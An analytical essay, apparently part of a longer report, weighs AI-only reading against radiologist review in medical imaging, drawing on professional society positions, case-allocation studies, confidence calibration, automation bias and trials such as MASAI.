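The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Advancing radiology in 2026* calls for a dedicated network to oversee AI. It also asks for more staff and more mammography machines, because patients are waiting longer than ever for imaging. *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, published in McGill University's magazine Delve, goes further. It advises radiologists to publish their own guidelines for autonomous reading, with fallback procedures and incident reports, before legislators impose something more restrictive.

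The Royal College sees the physician as a safeguard that better evidence might one day make unnecessary, while RANZCR treats the physician as a permanent part of the process. Two arguments support these positions, and one would hold up better than the other if AI improved.

### A judgement about a patient

One argument is that a report is a medical judgement about a particular patient. The Royal College's draft lists symptoms, earlier images, blood tests and tissue sample results among the things a radiologist considers. Suppose a man who has been coughing up blood has a clear chest X-ray. A radiologist who knows about the blood may well recommend a CT scan, because an X-ray can miss a tumour. An AI given only the film would report it as normal, which would describe the film correctly but could falsely reassure the man.

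The patient's referring doctor also knows about the blood and can order the CT scan herself. AI-only reading would leave more of this judgement to her, which is fine if she understands how little a clear X-ray rules out. But a busy doctor may take "normal" to mean that no further tests are needed.

The argument is much weaker for screening mammograms, where most of the useful context is in the woman's earlier images, which software can also examine. The ACR itself expects software to get better at using context. In its February letter to the health department, it described a hypothetical case in which a radiologist finds an unexplained liver lesion and an AI reviews the patient's earlier scans, laboratory results and clinical notes to suggest the most likely diagnoses. If that is realistic, the failure to consider context is a limitation of today's narrow tools and a poor basis for a permanent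 rule.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

The other argument is that a physician limits the harm from mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The American College of Radiology makes this argument for a qualified end-user, saying that someone who could do the work without the AI can help reduce the risks of using it. The AI may start to make errors that no trial covered when a hospital updates a scanner's software or begins to see patients unlike those in the training data. The RSNA says many practices have already found that AI performs worse than expected on their own patients.

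Such errors can also spread further than a radiologist's, because the same program can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, while radiologists differ in their weaknesses. Brady and colleagues repeat an earlier warning from the societies about "systemic errors with high consequence". They write that with nearly all current products, the radiologist usually notices when the AI is wrong about a patient before the report goes out.

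This is the better of the two arguments because it holds even if the AI is more accurate on average. A radiologist who misses more cancers overall may still be worth having if she catches some that the AI misses. But she has to judge the image independently, and automation bias may prevent this, especially when she is tired or has a heavy workload. Departments with too few radiologists stand to gain the most from AI but are the least able to supervise it well. The societies can require a physician's signature on every study, but a signature doesn't prove that she examined the image properly.

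The ACR's draft law would require hospitals to record how often physicians overrule the AI. This would at least provide some evidence on the value of physician review, but someone would then need to follow up those patients, since a radiologist can also overrule an AI that was right.

### Are radiologists protecting their jobs?

Critics suspect that the societies are defending their members' incomes. The Cicero Institute, an American advocacy group, has published a model bill for states, the *AI Medical Services Act* (2026). It includes an "Anti-Protectionism" finding that regulation must not serve to protect the economic interests of human incumbents. The institute compares medical AI with nurse practitioners and telemedicine, which it says gained acceptance by the same route.

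Radiologists have money at stake. Delve gives the example of 25,000 chest X-rays a year for people applying for Canadian visas. Radiologists would earn $250,000 for reading them at about $10 a film, and most of the films are presumably normal. In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR) has asked Medicare to pay clinicians for their work with AI, including time spent validating its output. It wants this money to come from outside the existing budget for physicians' fees, where any new payment means cuts to others. Together with the draft law, this looks bad, because the ACR would make the physician's check compulsory and have the public pay extra for it. The ACR has also asked the FDA to make manufacturers take part in a national monitoring registry, and gives its own registry as an example.

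These requests are less damning if the check is necessary, because somebody has to do the work.

The Harrison.ai petition is a better test of motive because it barely threatened radiologists' fees. Physicians would still have read every study and charged for it, yet the RSNA opposed the petition and the ACR asked for tighter conditions. The FDA, which has no stake in radiologists' incomes, rejected it for some of the same reasons. The ACR's members did have some self-interest, since they complained that the exemption would leave them with more unpaid checking and uncertain liability. Even so, the episode suggests that the societies have reasons for caution about AI beyond protecting jobs.

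The charge of financial self-interest is weaker in Britain, because most consultants draw a salary from the health service and already have more scans than they can read. They would lose little if AI cleared some X-rays. The Royal College is also more open to autonomous AI than the ACR or RANZCR, as one would expect if money influenced these positions, but three societies are too few to show that it does.

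Supporters of AI-only reading also have financial interests. Katz would save on salaries, and Vara and Harrison.ai sell software. Some radiologists have ties to AI companies, which Brady and colleagues list as a conflict of interest, so the profession has financial interests on both sides.

Radiologists also know things about these products that regulators and hospital executives may not. The ACR told the FDA, for example, that manufacturers have sometimes described the intended user vaguely, without distinguishing the physician who interprets the image from other staff who only see the AI's output. This can lead hospitals to use the software in riskier ways. People who work with the software every day are well placed to notice such problems, even if they have a financial interest in the outcome.

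Radiologists' financial interest in reading images is a good reason to want trials run by people with nothing to gain from the result. But it isn't evidence of whether an AI fails on an unfamiliar scanner, and a rule that protects radiologists' incomes may also protect patients. It is more reasonable to suspect a professional society's motives when it says no evidence could change its mind, as the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) comes close to doing, because then there is nothing for a trial to test.

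## The case for dividing studies between AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol think the other camps are each partly right, but they propose role separation, which gives the AI and the radiologist different tasks or different patients. In a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, they rejected both complete automation and the usual arrangement in which a radiologist and an AI work on the same image. In that arrangement, radiologists sometimes accept the AI's mistakes and sometimes ignore its correct findings. They are "afraid to trust AI fully, but too reliant to ignore it", Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025).

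### Three workflows

In the AI-first workflow, software prepares the case and a radiologist interprets the image. For the man with a cough and a history of lung cancer, the AI might find and summarise the records of his cancer before the radiologist opens the image. According to AuntMinnie, Rajpurkar and Topol think software has to get much better at handling this kind of context before hospitals can use it widely.

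In the doctor-first workflow, the radiologist reads the film and describes what she sees, and the AI then turns her findings into a short conclusion with a diagnosis and recommended follow-up.

They favour the third workflow, case allocation, in which each study goes to the AI, to a radiologist or to both. In the simplest version, the AI rules out normal studies. Other versions assign readers according to the patient's risk or the complexity of the case. Only case allocation involves AI-only reading, so a hospital could adopt either of the first two workflows and still have a physician involved in every study.

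Rajpurkar and Topol expect the boundaries between the workflows to "often blur", according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*. Rajpurkar gives the example of a trauma centre where AI reviews chest X-rays first overnight, but doctors review them first when the centre is teaching trainees. But if a radiologist reads the overnight X-rays in the morning with the AI's findings in view, the hospital is using assisted reading again, with the biases that separating the roles is supposed to avoid.

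### A day at a screening unit

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands tried case allocation on 41,469 mammograms from the Dutch screening programme, taken between 2003 and 2018. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how it works. The AI gives each mammogram a cancer score and a separate estimate of how uncertain that score is. Together they determine what happens to the woman:

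| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Low cancer score | Normal result, no radiologist | Two radiologists read |
| High cancer score | Recall, no radiologist | Two radiologists read |

Suppose a unit following this rule screens 200 women in a day, with results in the same proportions as in the Dutch data. The AI reads 76 of the mammograms with enough certainty to decide alone, sending normal results to about 75 women and recalling one. Radiologists double-read the other 124 mammograms and recall about four women. They do 248 readings that day instead of 400. Together, the AI and the radiologists find one or two cancers.

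One of the Dutch women, aged 67, shows why the second number matters. Her cancer score was too low for a recall, but the AI marked it as uncertain, so under this rule her mammogram would have gone to radiologists. Both radiologists who originally read it recalled her, and she had invasive cancer. The same rule would have missed an early cancer in a 52-year-old woman. The AI classified her mammogram as normal and marked the result as certain, but one of her two radiologists had suspected cancer, and further tests found ductal carcinoma in situ, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue.

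Overall, the strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for ordinary double reading, with almost the same number of recalls. The study was a simulation on old images, and Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. Verboom also suggested that women might find the arrangement more acceptable if radiologists checked the AI's recalls. These checks would add only one mammogram to the day's list in the imaginary unit, so they seem well worth doing.

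### Better on some studies, worse overall

Dividing studies can work even when the AI is less accurate than radiologists on average. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with German mammograms, including 82,851 from two sites that had supplied no training data. At those two sites, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, while the average radiologist found 87.2% and raised fewer false alarms. When the AI decided only the studies it was confident about and a radiologist decided the rest, together they found 89.8% of the cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologist alone. The AI cleared 63% of the studies.

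The AI scored each mammogram against two thresholds. It cleared those below the lower one and sent the rest to the radiologist. If she saw nothing suspicious, a "safety net" warned her, but only about mammograms that scored above the upper threshold. Clearing a mammogram can't find a cancer that the radiologist would have missed, so the whole gain in sensitivity came from the safety net. A programme that used the AI only to clear mammograms would save the same work but find slightly fewer cancers than its radiologists did before.

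Vara funded the study and employed some of its authors. The analysis included only cancers that screening had found, which leaves out those that both original readers missed, and it assumed that radiologists would accept every warning.

A prospective study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 provides stronger evidence. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, the detection rate rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. Here too, the extra cancers must have been found in the mammograms radiologists read, since the AI classified the others as low risk.

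### What the confidence score has to do

Dividing studies between AI and radiologists depends on a confidence score that is lower when the AI is wrong. If an AI is correct on 90% of studies and gives every one a confidence score of 90%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but a hospital can't use them to pick out the 10% that need a radiologist.

Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, found this kind of failure in eight models that answer questions about images, one of them adapted for medicine. They gave each model single slices from brain MRI scans and asked it to say whether each slice showed a tumour or other gross abnormality, and to state its confidence. For every possible confidence threshold, they then calculated the coverage (the share of slices the model would decide alone) and the error rate among those slices.

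On slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate to 5% or less. When the limit was 10%, one model could decide 24.4% of the slices and the others at most 2.5%. The best of them, Gemma-4-12B, was on average 97% confident when it reported an abnormality, whether or not it was right. Recalibration would not help, because it changes the confidence scores but not the ranking of the slices.

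Two models made few errors on slices from healthy volunteers without passing any to a clinician, but both were among the worst at finding tumours in patients. Hospitals therefore need to test the score on the kinds of patients the AI will serve, including enough who have disease.

These were fairly small models judging isolated slices, so their failure doesn't show that certified mammography software would fail. But Verboom also found that a cancer score can be a poor guide to certainty, because neural networks tend to be overconfident. The Dutch strategy therefore used a separate measure based on entropy, which is highest when a prediction is close to fifty-fifty. Training may also help. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a method that brought an AI's stated confidence in its reports closer to clinicians' ratings, though the clinicians rated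 only 50 reports.

Even a good AI score has to be compared with radiologists' scores on the same studies. On the Dutch mammograms where the AI was certain, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists. A programme might accept slightly lower sensitivity on the studies it gave to the AI in exchange for a 38% cut in workload.

### An independent second opinion

Leibig and colleagues' system hides the AI's classification when it refers a study to a radiologist, so that the radiologist forms an independent view. Seeing the AI's answers may gradually change how radiologists judge studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the blood clots in the lungs that an AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or begun to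 check it less carefully.

Rajpurkar has since proposed a rule for the studies that AI and radiologists share. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026), the rule decides whether the radiologist sees the AI's answer based on how confident each of them is. Showing the answer cut errors by 10 percentage points when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident.

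Even when the AI's answer is hidden, a radiologist who receives a study knows that the AI did not clear it. Nash and colleagues warn that false alarms could bias the people who read the flagged films. They also suggest giving radiologists a random selection of normal films, mainly to maintain their sense of what normal looks like. Radiologists would then also be unable to infer the AI's opinion from a film's presence on the worklist.

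### Deciding whether software can work alone

In the radiology societies' joint statement of 2024, Brady and colleagues want regulators to distinguish clearly between software that advises, software that is partly automated and software that acts alone, and to demand more evidence and a longer record of real use as autonomy increases. A manufacturer's accuracy figures may not hold in another hospital, so that hospital should also find out how the software fails.

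Supporters of dividing studies consider how often an error will happen, whether anyone will notice it, whether someone can correct it, and how much harm it will do. If AI reads a mammogram alone and misses a cancer, no radiologist will notice, and the harm may be severe. Such errors must therefore be very rare, or the programme needs another way to catch them. With assisted reading, a higher error rate might be tolerable because the radiologist could still see the cancer.

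They also recommend checking individual images. Software can test whether an image resembles those the AI was trained on, or compare the AI's answer with a second AI's. These checks help because the AI's confidence score can be high even on an image unlike anything in its training data. Monitoring should be in place before the AI starts working alone.

Brady and colleagues expected that even a declaration that a study was normal would need human supervision "for some time", but the statement does not specify what result would make supervision unnecessary.

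### The proposal for British chest X-rays

Nash and colleagues, the mainly Oxford-based group whose case for faster reports was discussed earlier, apply this thinking to chest X-rays. They would let AI report the normal ones, under several conditions, and leave the rest to people.

Dividing studies between AI and radiologists first requires an agreed definition of "normal", which is hard to reach. An old rib fracture may not matter, and an expected change after surgery can look alarming to someone who doesn't know about the operation. One study that Nash and colleagues cite counted a film as normal only if it had no abnormal findings, including long-standing changes, and put films with minor findings in a separate category, "unremarkable". If AI may clear only normal films, it will save little work in a hospital with many elderly patients. If it may also clear unremarkable ones, someone has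 to decide which findings are minor. Nash and colleagues want the definition settled by professional consensus or by regulators before hospitals start, and want manufacturers to disclose the one they used.

Radiologists would then read a random sample of the films that the AI had cleared, because staff report too few problems with medical devices for a hospital to rely on their reports. The hospital would also check how well the AI performs in different groups of patients, since some studies have found lower sensitivity in ethnic minorities.

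Reports would carry a label stating that AI produced them, and patients could opt out. Nash and colleagues trace the opt-out to British data protection law, which gives people rights over significant decisions made solely by machines. A doctor who saw the label would know that nobody had looked at the film yet, and could ask for a radiologist's reading. But she would need a reason to ask, so review on request is most useful when the patient's symptoms don't fit the result, and does little for a patient whose early tumour has caused no symptoms.

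Nash and colleagues want a group of radiologists, radiographers, patients, regulators, manufacturers and referring doctors to work out the details. Rajpurkar and Topol's conditions are more general. They want pilot programmes that measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, with the results published. They also suggest that independent bodies certify that an AI works in clinical practice, while the FDA continues to oversee its safety.

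### Replacement by stages

Those who want a physician to review every study can argue that dividing studies between AI and radiologists is a gradual form of full replacement. Leibig and colleagues came close to saying this when they wrote that their approach would let programmes "iteratively work towards automating more screening decisions", and that the share of studies the AI could decide accurately should grow. In 2022 they still expected a radiologist to confirm the AI's normal reports. Vara's European certificate, which followed in September 2026, removes that step and covers 32 countries, according to Blake (2026) in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

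Gradual change is acceptable if each step has its own evidence, as Brady and colleagues ask. The danger is that good results from one step will be used to justify the next. When Leibig and colleagues let the AI clear 73.8% of studies instead of 63%, with the same safety net, sensitivity fell from 89.8% to 88.3%. This was still better than the average radiologist's 87.2%, so the change looks fine on the overall figures. But the AI was less confident about the additional 11% of studies, and when it cleared them, it missed cancers that the radiologist would have found. A programme that wants to extend AI-only reading should therefore compare the AI with radiologists on the studies it plans to add.

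### Are radiologists better at the hard cases?

Supporters of full replacement object that dividing studies leaves radiologists with some on which they may be less accurate than the AI. A radiologist won't necessarily do better on a study just because the AI has low confidence in its reading. If the AI would read 850 of 1,000 such studies correctly and a radiologist 820, sending them all to the radiologist would add 30 errors.

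Referring the studies the AI was unsure about to radiologists made sense in Leibig and colleagues' data. Their AI was worse than radiologists overall but better on the studies where it was confident, so radiologists must have been better on the rest. They might not have that advantage over a stronger AI. In the Dutch study, the AI was more often uncertain about younger women with dense breasts, and dense tissue makes tumours harder for radiologists to see too.

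This complaint applies more strongly to the doctor-first workflow, because a radiologist does all the reading. In *AI Reads First*, Blackstone (2026) objects to radiologists who want AI only for administrative work: "paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did." The objection is fair if AI reads better than radiologists do, but it does not show that AI reads better on every kind of study.

Radiologists and AI make partly different mistakes, as Curtis Langlotz points out in Knowable Magazine. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that well-designed role separation may let each compensate for the other. But a radiologist can't compensate for an error on a study she never sees. Their different mistakes are a better argument for having both read the same study independently, as when AI replaces one of the two readers in breast screening. Dividing studies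 between them improves accuracy only to the extent that each study goes to the better reader.

Rajpurkar does not regard the division as permanent. He told Orenstein (2025), in *Getting Along With AI*, that the evidence of bias comes from narrow tools, and that AI able to detect many conditions at once might work with radiologists in ways that make both more accurate. Rajpurkar co-founded a company that develops such AI, so he has a financial interest in that prediction. If he is right, better AI could be a reason to bring radiologists back to studies they had given up.

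## Whether a radiologist's review improves or worsens a better AI's readings

A radiologist who reviews an AI's readings will correct some of its mistakes and overturn some readings that were right. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 chest X-rays into normal and abnormal and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the mistakes removes 20 errors. If she also overturns 20 of the 950 correct readings, or about 2.1%, the total number of errors stays the same, and if she overturns more, it rises.

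The general rule needs three quantities: e, the share of studies on which the AI errs; c, the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects; and w, the share of correct readings that she overturns. After review, the error rate is e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w. This is lower than the AI's own error rate only when

e × c > (1 − e) × w

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. If an AI errs on 1% of studies, the same reviewer corrects 4 of the 10 errors in every 1,000 studies. To improve the results overall, she has to wrongly overturn fewer than 4 of the 990 correct readings, or about 0.4%. A radiologist who wrongly overturns 1% of correct readings would improve the first AI's results but worsen the second's.

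When a radiologist overrules the AI on a yes-or-no reading, one of them is wrong, so her review reduces errors only if she is right in more than half of these disagreements. She can be less accurate than the AI overall and still reduce errors, provided she overrules it rarely and for good reason.

### Missed disease and false alarms

This rule counts all errors equally, but a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall. In the earlier screening example, the AI at its bolder setting cleared 6,935 of 10,000 women, including 5 with cancer. Suppose a radiologist reviews the cleared mammograms, finds 2 of those cancers and unnecessarily recalls 1% of the healthy women, or 69 women. Her review increases the total number of errors. It is still worthwhile if missing one cancer is worse than about 35 unnecessary recalls, and many women would probably accept that trade-off.

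Reviewing the flagged mammograms is much easier to justify. The AI flagged 31% of the women, far more than a programme could recall for further tests. If the radiologist dismisses 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismisses 5% of the cancers, she spares 2,673 healthy women those tests but misses about 5 cancers.

When AI clears normal studies on its own, radiologists still review the studies it flags. Figures for all studies combined can therefore mislead, because a radiologist might help a lot with the flagged studies and very little with the cleared ones.

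### What a less accurate reader can add

Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, thinks it would be a mistake to drop radiologists just because AI is more accurate. In Knowable Magazine, he imagines an AI that finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans, while radiologists find 90%. He argues that the radiologists would still find some of the 5% the AI missed, because human and machine intelligence are different.

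If the AI and the radiologist miss nodules independently, the gain is large. Of every 1,000 nodules, both would find 855, only the AI would find 95, only the radiologist would find 45, and both would miss 5. Together they would find 99.5%, compared with 95% for the AI alone.

They would also raise more false alarms. Suppose each wrongly marks 10% of the scans that contain no nodule. If the hospital follows up every scan that either marks, and their false alarms are independent too, the false-alarm rate rises to 19%. In 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a nodule, the pair would find four or five more nodules than the AI alone and raise 81 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra nodule.

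Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a faint nodule beside a blood vessel is hard for anyone to see. If the radiologist misses every nodule that the AI misses, she adds nothing and the pair finds 95%. Some evidence suggests that the cancers missed by AI and by radiologists may overlap more as AI improves. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial mammography system on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions gave the highest score to only about 45% of the cancers that radiologists had not found at screening and that were diagnosed before the next one. A high score is not the same as a detection, but the upgrade seems to have helped mainly with cancers that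 a radiologist would have found anyway, which would leave her fewer of the AI's errors to correct.

Langlotz's pair also depends on the radiologist accepting enough of the AI's findings. If she rejects more than 45 (about 47%) of the 95 nodules that only the AI detected, the pair finds fewer nodules than the AI alone.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias makes reviewers correct a smaller share of the AI's errors. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's predictions were wrong. The magazine distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, in which a long run of correct answers makes people less vigilant.

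The opposite fault, automation neglect, is giving the AI's output too little weight. It was the more common fault in the experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw an AI's estimated probability for each finding, the patient's clinical history, or both. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital assessed the same patients, and the researchers treated their average opinion as the correct answer.

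Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen abnormal study a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. The AI's AUC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. A formula that best combined the AI's estimate with a radiologist's unaided estimate had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained useful information that the AI's didn't.

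Showing radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, and the radiologists took 4% longer. Seeing the AI's estimates made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. Even when the estimates helped, the AI alone was more accurate than a radiologist who could see them. AI-only clearing would be limited to studies like these, which the AI confidently rates as normal. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI.

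To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises her opinion:

final log-odds = d × (log-odds from her own reading) + b × (evidence from the AI)

Someone who combined independent evidence perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1. The best-fitting values were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should raise it to 50%. With the fitted weights, she would raise it to about 30%.

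Neglect alone would only have made the AI less helpful. The harm came from a second mistake, treating the AI's estimate as independent of the radiologist's own even though both were based on the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might see an obvious shadow of a kind that the AI usually scores at 80%, but this time the AI scores it at 40%. She becomes more suspicious, because 40% would be concerning in a patient she knew nothing about. But the AI usually scores such shadows much higher, so 40% should reassure her. The researchers estimate that this mistake led radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments.

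Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and few to both. One of the four authors, Pranav Rajpurkar, has argued elsewhere for this kind of role separation. The experiment has other limits, including that the AI dates from 2019 and the main results cover two broad findings. The researchers also judged the AI against expert opinion, so if it saw something real that the experts missed, they counted that as an error. This would make the AI look worse than it was, and so would the experts having the clinical history when the AI did not.

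*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found neglect of AI advice in a separate experiment. But the effect of assistance depends somewhat on what is counted. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on the same 227 radiologists for 15 findings instead of two. The radiologists' yes-or-no accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it, so assistance removed about one error in twenty.

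### Overruling the AI on real patients

No patient's treatment depended on these answers, and radiologists may behave differently in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists at a large American health system, before and after it introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one. They rejected the AI's finding of a clot in 1.7% of all scans and diagnosed a clot it had not reported in another 1.6%.

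Review helps here if the radiologists were right in most of those disagreements, or in enough of the important ones. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days, which gives some evidence of who was right. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both the AI and the radiologist reported no clot on 54% of the second scans. This may seem to show that radiologists were wrong about half the time when they overruled a negative AI result.

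It doesn't show that, because clots can disappear with treatment. When the AI and the radiologist had both seen a clot on the first scan, both saw one again on only 36% of second scans, but that doesn't mean the other first readings were mostly wrong. The patients who had a second scan were also unusual, making up only 3.8% of all patients, and the percentages imply that only about 50 of them had a clot that the radiologist alone had reported. In another group, about half that size, the radiologist had rejected a clot that the AI reported, and both reported one on 31% of the second scans. Some of those may have been clots that the radiologist had wrongly dismissed, and others may have formed later.

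The variation between radiologists is more informative. Even after five years with the AI, some rejected half of the clots it reported, while others accepted nearly all. Their years of experience did not explain the difference. Unless their patients were very different, some of these radiologists must have been overruling the AI too often or too rarely. Patient deaths and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot both stayed about the same after radiologists began using the AI. Any effects the radiologists and the AI had on each other's accuracy were either too small to show up in those totals or cancelled out.

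### Comparisons that include the AI alone

Many studies show that radiologists read better with AI than without it. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports gains in sensitivity of 3.6 to 13 percentage points on X-rays. These gains are a good reason to give radiologists AI, but showing that the AI needs a radiologist requires comparing radiologists using AI with the AI alone.

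In the biggest recent reader study of this kind, the AI alone did better than readers using it. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, had 61 readers from 17 countries assess MRI scans from 360 men, with and without AI. The AUC was 0.882 for readers alone, 0.916 for readers with AI and 0.947 for the AI alone, so assistance closed only about half of the gap between the readers and the AI. The study used tissue samples or at least three years of follow-up to establish who had cancer, which is a stronger standard than expert opinion. But most of the scans came from hospitals that had also supplied the AI's training data, and a third of the men had significant cancer, a very different mix from a screening programme's.

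A smaller study shows how much depends on the weight given to each kind of error. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software that looks on abdominal X-rays for intussusception, a dangerous condition in which a child's bowel slides into itself:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Three radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| The same radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |
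| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The radiologists got better at recognising healthy children, but they still missed more than half of the sick ones, most of whom the AI had found. If one child in ten has the condition, radiologists with AI make fewer total errors than the AI alone. But the AI alone is better if a missed case counts for more than about three false alarms, as it surely should with a bowel obstruction in a small child.

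Other results favour pairing radiologists with AI. In *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked six radiologists to sort 500 mammography cases into the standard categories of suspicion. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. The AI alone scored 52.9%. With its help, mid-level radiologists scored 56.4%, senior ones 55.0% and junior ones 52.5%. All of them also read faster with the AI's help. With only two radiologists at each level, the differences between levels may be due to chance. The categories also reflect how suspicious an image looks to radiologists, so the study can't show that the pair would find more cancers.

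Better evidence for pairing a radiologist with AI comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective study of breast screening in which radiologists read without seeing the AI's results. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, for every 100 cancers found by two radiologists, the AI and one radiologist found 104 and the AI alone found 98. The AI alone was statistically no worse than two radiologists, but adding an independent radiologist increased the number of cancers found by about 6%, which is the benefit Langlotz expects. Even when the AI read alone, mammograms it scored above its threshold went to a consensus meeting where radiologists could dismiss false alarms, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains.

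For broken bones, the AI may not be the better reader. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* found that AI alone did not consistently beat experienced radiologists, particularly on subtle or complex fractures. It recommends using AI as a safety net for the person reading the images.

In these studies, radiologists and AI together did best when they were about equally accurate, or when the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Together they did worse than the AI alone on prostate scans, where the AI was clearly more accurate. That fits the accuracy condition, since a much better AI leaves radiologists fewer errors to correct and more correct readings that they might change by mistake. There are too few studies, on too many different tasks, to say how much better an AI must be before a radiologist's review makes its readings worse.

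### The Swedish randomised trial

Supporters of assisted reading can cite the MASAI trial, which is stronger evidence than any of these reader studies. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening programme to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, which ran the trial.

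Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). That difference could be due to chance, but it makes it unlikely that radiologists using AI found more cancers at screening but missed others they would have caught without it.

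MASAI is good evidence that AI and radiologists together can do better than two radiologists, in ordinary use and without more false alarms. It is also a reason not to treat the chest X-ray experiment as proof that radiologists can't benefit from AI.

But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what the radiologists added to the AI. They may have found cancers to which it had given low scores, dismissed cancers that it had marked correctly, or both. Without a group of women whose mammograms only the AI read, we can't tell whether the AI would have done better alone or much worse. In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) write that fully autonomous reporting is not supported by either MASAI or a British trial in which AI replaced the second reader and cut human reading by 46%.

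MASAI's records could still answer part of the question. Among women with the lowest AI scores, AI-only clearing would have missed the cancers that radiologists found, but it would also have avoided their recalls of healthy women. Together, these counts would show what review achieves on the studies that a programme would be most likely to leave to AI.

### Could radiologists review AI better?

If radiologists had made the best use of the AI in the chest X-ray experiment, the two together would have been more accurate than either alone. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more cases would then be worth giving to a radiologist with AI. But it may be hard to teach radiologists to use AI better. Before the experiment, those taking part had read how the software worked and how it compared with radiologists, looked at 50 examples of its output and answered questions to show that they understood.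 About 60% had already used AI at work. Only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so simple distrust doesn't explain why they gave it so little weight.

The researchers also offered some of the radiologists a $120 bonus that depended on accuracy, but it made no significant difference. Incentives work best on people who know how to do better and aren't trying. These radiologists seem to have been trying already, since they did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same films for Stanford's patients.

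Martin's analysis suggests a more specific aim for training, which is to teach radiologists to judge their own accuracy. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI. The gain was about half a percentage point larger for a difference of one standard deviation in calibration. This is a correlation, so the training might not have the same effect, but it would be inexpensive to try.

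Nina Kottler, the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests in Knowable Magazine that radiologists learn when a particular tool fails, for instance that it will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved. This is promising because a radiologist who knows where errors are likely can correct more of them without overruling the AI more often on other scans. But in a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of physicians said they had received no training about AI.

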